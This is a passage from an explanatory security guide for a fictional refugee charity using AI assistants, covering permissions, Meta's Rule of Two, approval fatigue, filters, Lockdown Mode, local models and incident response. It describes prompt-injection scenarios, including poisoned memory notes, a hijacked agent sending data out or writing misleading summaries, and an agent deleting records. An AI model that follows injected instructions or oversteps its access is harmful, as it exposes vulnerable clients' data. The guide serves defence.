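Removing a connector is the next best choice, because it can break up the lethal trifecta that Willison warns about. The charity can see which files it has connected, but not every route by which the supplier's software might contact the internet. Microsoft itself missed several. Disconnecting the files therefore protects more reliably than switching off web access, but it disrupts work more, because staff without web access in the tool can still search in an ordinary browser.

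Where a tool does need access, giving it only the permissions its task requires, known as least privilege, limits the damage it can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take. At the charity, the agent would have its own account that can open one folder and can't delete anything. The PocketOS deletion happened without such limits, as the agent used a key that people had created for managing web addresses.

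Tight permissions can also reveal an attack. David C expects attackers to need several attempts before an injection works, so a series of refused requests may be an early warning. He recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and requested actions. But those logs will contain clients' details, so the charity has to protect them as carefully as the case files, and somebody has to read them. A charity without a specialist could at least ask its supplier for an automatic alert when the database refuses several requests in a row.

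### Two rules for agents that read strangers' messages

Under the NCSC's rule, a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A caseworker may read case files and send letters in the charity's name. But once the caseworker's AI assistant has a stranger's email in its context, it should lose access to the files and outgoing mail, because a stranger may only write to the inbox. If it reads a client's message and a landlord's letter together, it should be able to do only what both people are entitled to do, which is very little.

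If the charity applies the rule strictly, it can't have the assistant it mainly wants, one that reads an email, looks up the case and replies. The software must also identify who wrote each piece of text, but a forwarded message may have five authors, and an intruder using a client's email account looks like the client. The rule also doesn't prevent lies, since a landlord who is allowed to send the charity a letter could put a false date in it.

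Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a looser test. Until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes text that an outsider could have written;
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

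A session here means one continuous context. If a task needs all three properties, a person has to supervise it, or there has to be some other reliable check. The invented charity could comply in three ways.

| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text | It reads and acts only on documents that staff wrote | Somebody pastes a landlord's letter into a staff note |
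| Private data | It researches conditions abroad in a browser with no accounts logged in | It relies on a false page or fills in the wrong public form |
| Changing or sending | It reads incoming mail and case files, but a caseworker sends every reply | The draft leaves out a hearing date, and she doesn't notice |

An agent can also switch from one arrangement to another. In Meta's example, it first browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This is safe only if the agent can't regain that ability during the session, because text from the web is still in its context.

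In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because his own "lethal trifecta" covers only data theft, whereas the Rule of Two also covers agents that change things. But Meta's diagram marked an agent that reads outside text and can change things as "safe" if it had no private data, and Willison soon objected that such an agent can still do harm. For example, a hijacked agent could fill the charity's public booking calendar with false appointments, leaving no free slots for clients. Meta's team accepted the criticism, changed the diagram and described the rule as a minimum.

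mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) raises another problem, which is whether "changing something" includes changing the agent's own internal state. Suppose that on Monday the assistant reads a stranger's email and the case files but can't send anything. It saves a note to its memory. On Tuesday, in a new session, it reads only staff documents and is allowed to send mail. Each session has two properties, so both appear to comply. But if the stranger's instruction is in the saved note, Tuesday's session has all three. The charity should switch memory off for such a tool, or treat everything in it as outside text.

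The rule can also be too strict. An email sorter has all three properties because it reads outside text, which often contains private details, and changes the mailbox by adding labels. But its worst mistake is a wrong label, which the charity can manage if someone reads the emails labelled routine each day. Counting properties can quickly reveal a dangerous combination, but the charity then has to assess how bad the outcome could be.

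### When approval becomes a habit

Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy its rule and still fail because the user confirms a warning without reading it. This approval fatigue gets worse as requests become more frequent and more of them are harmless.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests, or about 13 for each one they refused. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but it does show that they got used to approving. Suppose that one draft in 1,000 at the invented charity would send a client's details to the wrong person. A caseworker who approves 20 drafts a day would meet one about every ten weeks, after roughly a thousand harmless ones. Doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues sent faulty AI drafts even though errors were much more frequent there,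 which gave them more reason to stay alert.

The charity can reduce the number of approval requests by having the tool ask only before actions that would be hard to undo, such as sending a message outside the charity, making a payment, deleting data or changing a client's address. It can also restrict the tool's access. Anthropic found in its own use of Claude Code that confining the agent to approved folders and network connections cut permission requests by 84%, because the agent no longer needed permission for actions within those limits.

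The approval screen needs to show the caseworker the actual recipient, the full text and any attachments. A summary written by the assistant is no substitute, because an attacker who controls the assistant can make the summary reassuring. For payments, a second person should check the account number against a record that the assistant can't edit.

The charity should count checking time when deciding whether a tool is worth having. Spending 40 minutes a day checking the 20 replies adds up to about 147 hours over 220 working days. If the assistant saves five minutes on each reply, it saves 100 minutes a day before checking and 60 after. A caseworker who spends only ten seconds on each draft will appear to save much more time, but only because she is no longer checking the drafts.

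### Filters, training and written policies

Filters come last because attackers can adapt to them. According to Willison's article, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human attackers defeated all twelve in a competition with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund.

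That study did not test the complete commercial products of late 2026, and newer models have done much better in their suppliers' tests. Filters usually come with the product and stop crude attacks, so the charity should leave them on, but it should not connect the case files just because a filter is in place.

Training people to spot attacks has worked poorly even against ordinary phishing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed about 19,500 employees of an American hospital system for eight months. Those who received training after falling for a simulated attack failed later simulations less often than untrained colleagues, but the difference was less than 2 percentage points. Hidden instructions should be even harder to spot, because the reader may see nothing unusual.

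Half a day of training is probably better used to teach things staff can control, such as which account to use, what never to paste into it and who to call when something looks wrong. There is little direct evidence that this works either, but volunteers need to know the rules before they can follow them. A written policy has the same limited purpose, and can establish in advance whether they may put a client's statement into a chatbot.

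### Lockdown Mode, and who should use it

Some products now have a restricted mode that applies several of these limits at once. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in February 2026, at first only for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. In June it began extending the mode to personal and ChatGPT Business accounts, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). These users can switch it on in the security settings if it is available to them.

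Lockdown Mode is meant to stop an injected instruction from sending data out. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages when the setting is on, and these may be out of date. It may not show images in ordinary answers. Agent mode, deep research (a feature that compiles long reports from the web) and file downloads for data analysis are turned off.

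The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* points out that Lockdown Mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. That is a serious loss for someone who researches companies all day. A caseworker who uses ChatGPT mainly to translate letters would lose much less, because she can still upload files herself, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection* notes.

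The mode leaves several gaps:

- A hidden instruction in an uploaded letter can still make the translation or summary wrong.
- Memory, the sharing of conversations and the use of chats for training stay as they were, so the user has to change those settings separately.
- It doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
- A user with a personal or Business account can turn it off for a single chat, which she may well do when a search fails.

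Connected apps need particular care. On personal and Business accounts, the mode blocks live access and changes to outside services when these conflict with its protections. In workspaces that an administrator manages through assigned roles, it doesn't automatically disable every app, so the administrator has to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. For example, a note in a shared calendar could expose stolen data if an outsider can read the calendar. OpenAI also says the mode doesn't guarantee that data won't get out.

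In February OpenAI said ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode was meant for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people didn't need it. A refugee charity caseworker whose files would interest a hostile government has at least as much reason to use it as an executive, even if she isn't well known. Her charity might think from OpenAI's description that the mode wasn't meant for it. She may also need protection for her phone. Apple has a separate feature, also called Lockdown Mode, which makes iPhones harder to infect with spyware but doesn't restrict ChatGPT.

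### Running a model on the charity's own computer

The developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download and run it. If the charity runs one on its own computer, a client's statement never goes to an AI provider, which therefore can't train on it, show it to a reviewer or hand it to a court.

A computer's memory limits which models it can run. The space a model needs, in gigabytes, is roughly its number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) in billions, multiplied by the bits used to store each one and divided by eight. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes about 4 GB, which fits on many laptops. Larger models are usually more capable, but Willison noted in late 2025 that MiniMax M2, then one of the best open-weight models, took up 230 GB and needed a desktop computer with 256 GB of memory.

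| | Hosted business account | Model on the charity's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the text | The provider and its subcontractors | Nobody outside, if the software works offline |
| Prompt injection | Possible | Possible |
| Invented or missing facts | Possible | Possible, and often more frequent with a small model |
| Updates and repairs | The provider | The charity |
| Annual cost for twelve staff | $1,152 at OpenAI's 2026 nonprofit price | About $1,700 (invented figures) |

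The last figure assumes a $2,000 computer that lasts four years and a technician who spends two hours a month on it at $50 an hour. The computer may also be slow if several caseworkers use it at once. In *Generative AI Guide for Civil Society*, Oh, Koh and Chang (2025) conclude that many civil society organisations may not be able to afford their own systems. They wrote the guide in South Korea with support from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of organisations working on technology and rights. They also report that many open-weight models handle Korean relatively poorly. The invented charity should therefore test any small model in Tigrinya or Pashto before buying a computer to run it.

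Poor maintenance can make a local model less private than a hosted one. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a popular program for running local models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so somebody had changed that setting or the network configuration. A charity using a local model also has to encrypt the disk, because a thief or border guard who takes the laptop may find the chat history on it.

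Some programs that run local models also offer hosted ones in the same menu. To check which kind she is using, the caseworker can disconnect the computer from the internet and ask for a translation. If she gets one, the model is local. Working offline also stops an attacker from getting data out, so a small local model is probably best used for a first translation of a confidential document, which a person then checks. If the charity connects the model to its mailbox and the web, it has the same dangerous combination as before, even though the model runs on its own computer.

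Oh and colleagues suggest Duck.ai, a service from the search company DuckDuckGo, as a compromise for chats. It removes information such as the user's internet address before passing the text to a model provider. This hides the volunteer who asked the question, but the provider still receives the client's name if the volunteer typed it. DuckDuckGo says its contracts require the providers to delete the text within 30 days, with limited exceptions.

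### What published guidance covers, and what bans do

Oh and colleagues' guide is one of the more useful documents for a small group because it contains a complete model policy with a commentary on each clause. They tell organisations to keep identity numbers, health information and interviews with victims out of prompts, and to replace identifying details when personal data needs analysis. They also recommend separating work accounts from personal ones, though they admit this costs money. They want staff to discuss the policy before the organisation adopts it, which should make them more likely to follow it.

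It needs adapting, though. The data rules forbid uploading the minutes of non-public meetings, but a sample table lists transcribing and summarising minutes as a permitted use. The table is only an illustration, but a busy director might copy both into one policy. Every use of generative AI also needs prior approval from a steering committee. If the committee meets every two months, a caseworker with a letter to translate won't wait for approval.

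The guide's larger gap is that it never mentions prompt injection. It warns that giving agents access to accounts could let those accounts be manipulated without the owner's knowledge, and it tells organisations to check what data passes to connected apps. But a group that followed every clause might still let an assistant read strangers' emails and confidential files together. The guide should add the Rule of Two or forbid that combination.

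In October 2026, Nigeria's National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) told organisations not to enter personal, confidential or official data into public AI tools, Nairametrics reported. It also said staff should use only approved tools for official work, remove or replace identifying details before entering information, and upload internal documents only with specific authorisation. These rules about what staff enter are sensible, but they amount to a ban on AI at work if an organisation hasn't approved any tool.

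A ban may push people to use personal accounts in secret. In one survey, 46% of knowledge workers said they would keep using AI despite a ban, though people may behave differently when their job is at stake. Nairametrics also cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which ordinary employee mistakes accounted for 8% of breaches, including cases where people sent company data to personal accounts for convenience. The report didn't compare workplaces with and without an AI ban.

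Better evidence comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing blocks increased. Employees might be more likely to obey a workplace ban because they could be disciplined, but they can also get around it more easily by using their own phones.

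A narrow ban with an alternative seems more likely to work. The invented charity could forbid entering client data into personal accounts, provide an approved account or an offline translator the same day, and name someone who can answer questions within an hour. If it can't provide an alternative yet, it should say so and expect some people to break the rule.

### The first hours after an incident

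Suppose at 4 p.m. on a Friday, a caseworker at the fictional charity asks her AI assistant to summarise an email from a letting agency. The assistant opens a web page that nobody mentioned, and a message appears saying it has updated its memory. She calls the director. One of them should deal with the accounts while the other works out who could be in danger.

1. **Stop the tool.** They photograph the screen, then stop the task. If the agent runs on the charity's own computer and won't stop, they disconnect the computer from the internet. Asking the assistant what it did is not a reliable way to find out, and it gives a hijacked tool another turn.
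2. **Revoke connectors and sessions.** They record the tool's permissions, then revoke them in the settings of the mailbox and shared drive. They sign the account out on every device, change the password and replace any access keys the tool could have read. Signing out of all ChatGPT sessions can take up to 30 minutes to reach other devices, so they shouldn't assume that it worked at once.
3. **Preserve the records.** They keep the conversation and save the suspicious email as a file, because forwarding it can lose technical details about its route. They export the activity logs before the system overwrites them. OpenAI offers its detailed compliance records to eligible Enterprise and Edu customers, so a small charity on a cheaper plan may have little besides its own screenshots.
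4. **Inspect what the attacker could have left behind.** They copy any unfamiliar memory notes and then delete them. They also look for new mail-forwarding rules, scheduled tasks and shared links, which could keep sending data out after the tool has stopped.
5. **Establish whose data was reachable.** They list the files the tool could open, the files it used in this conversation and any evidence that data left. An empty third list doesn't prove that nothing left.
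6. **Contact the provider.** They ask which files the tool retrieved, which outside addresses it contacted and whether other customers have reported the same thing. They also ask the provider in writing to preserve its logs.
7. **Warn people in danger.** This can't wait for a complete investigation. If the tool retrieved a list of a client's relatives abroad, she should hear about it that evening.
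8. **Notify authorities.** The director checks the legal deadlines and tells the insurer or funders if a contract requires it.

The steps overlap in practice. If a shelter's address may have leaked, somebody should phone the shelter while a colleague is still revoking connectors.

Warnings can cause harm too. A client's violent husband might read an email about the breach, and an unexpected call from abroad could draw attention to her parents. The caseworker should speak to the client through a channel they already know to be safe, with an interpreter if necessary, and let her decide whether and how to contact her family. The caseworker can say that the charity doesn't yet know whether anyone obtained the names. WFP took 17 days to tell aid recipients about its breach, which is a long time for someone who might need to move.

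Oh and colleagues' model policy is helpful for writing incident reports, which should record the date and time, the tool, the prompt, the output, what was wrong with it and who was affected. The policy also allows emergency measures before anyone has confirmed the cause. Its procedure does not cover connectors, sessions or saved memory, so a charity that adopts it should add steps for them.

Most of the same procedure applies when someone makes a mistake and there is no attacker. If a volunteer pastes a medical report into her personal chatbot, there may be no connector to revoke, but she should still record what she pasted and when, and ask whoever handles data protection before she deletes the chat.

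### The 72-hour rule and other legal duties

If the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to the charity, it must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. British law has the same deadline, and Nigeria's Data Protection Act also sets 72 hours. In the example, if the director is reasonably certain at 5 p.m. on Friday that personal data was compromised, she should plan to report by 5 p.m. on Monday and not count on extra time for the weekend.

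A breach is a security failure that leads to personal data being lost, destroyed, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. An agent that deletes client records can therefore cause a breach even if no outsider sees them. A member of staff using a chatbot can also cause one. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority described a breach in which an employee of a doctors' practice had entered patients' medical data into an AI chatbot against the practice's rules.

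The charity doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but it still has to keep a record. This exception might cover a rota of first names seen by one colleague who shouldn't have seen it, but almost certainly not a refugee's witness statement. If the charity doesn't have all the facts by Monday, it can send what it has and add the rest later. If it reports late, it has to explain why.

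When the risk to people is high, the charity also has to tell them without undue delay. It doesn't have to if the stolen data is unreadable, for example through strong encryption, or if the charity has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. Beacon's encryption wouldn't have met the first exception, because the attacker had valid credentials for reading the data.

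In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting breaches to authorities from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. A charity should keep to the 72-hour deadline unless it has confirmed that such a change is in force.

The GDPR also requires a contract with any supplier that processes personal data on the charity's behalf. The contract must limit the supplier to the charity's documented instructions, require security and confidentiality, control the use of subcontractors, and require the data to be returned or deleted when the service ends. The supplier must report breaches to the charity without undue delay, but the law sets no deadline in hours, so the charity should try to get one written into the contract. If a volunteer uses a personal chatbot account, the charity has no such contract with the provider.

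The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. Since August 2026 they have had to disclose deepfakes, which are AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that could pass as genuine. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to one, but a charity that has a chatbot built and offers it under its own name may count as the provider.

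The EU AI Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems would cover, for example, software that filters job applicants or decides, on a government's behalf, who gets public benefits. Drafting letters with a chatbot isn't normally a high-risk use. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest. Article 4, on staff training in AI, has applied since February 2025, but the Commission proposed weakening it, so organisations should check its current wording. Bans on certain manipulative or exploitative uses already apply to everyone.

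### Who can help

Access Now runs a Digital Security Helpline that gives activists, journalists and civil society groups free help 24 hours a day. Front Line Defenders has an emergency line for human rights defenders at risk, which is a better first call if someone may have to leave home. The Digital Defenders Partnership offers emergency grants, and SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, runs a helpline for people in West Asia and North Africa. Protect.ngo helps its member organisations.

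These services can help an organisation work out what happened and which accounts are still unsafe, but they can't force an AI provider to release its logs, and they don't replace a data protection lawyer. The charity should find out now which services will accept it and in which languages, and keep their phone numbers on paper with those of its supplier and regulator. On the Friday of the incident, the director should call from a phone that wasn't connected to the assistant.
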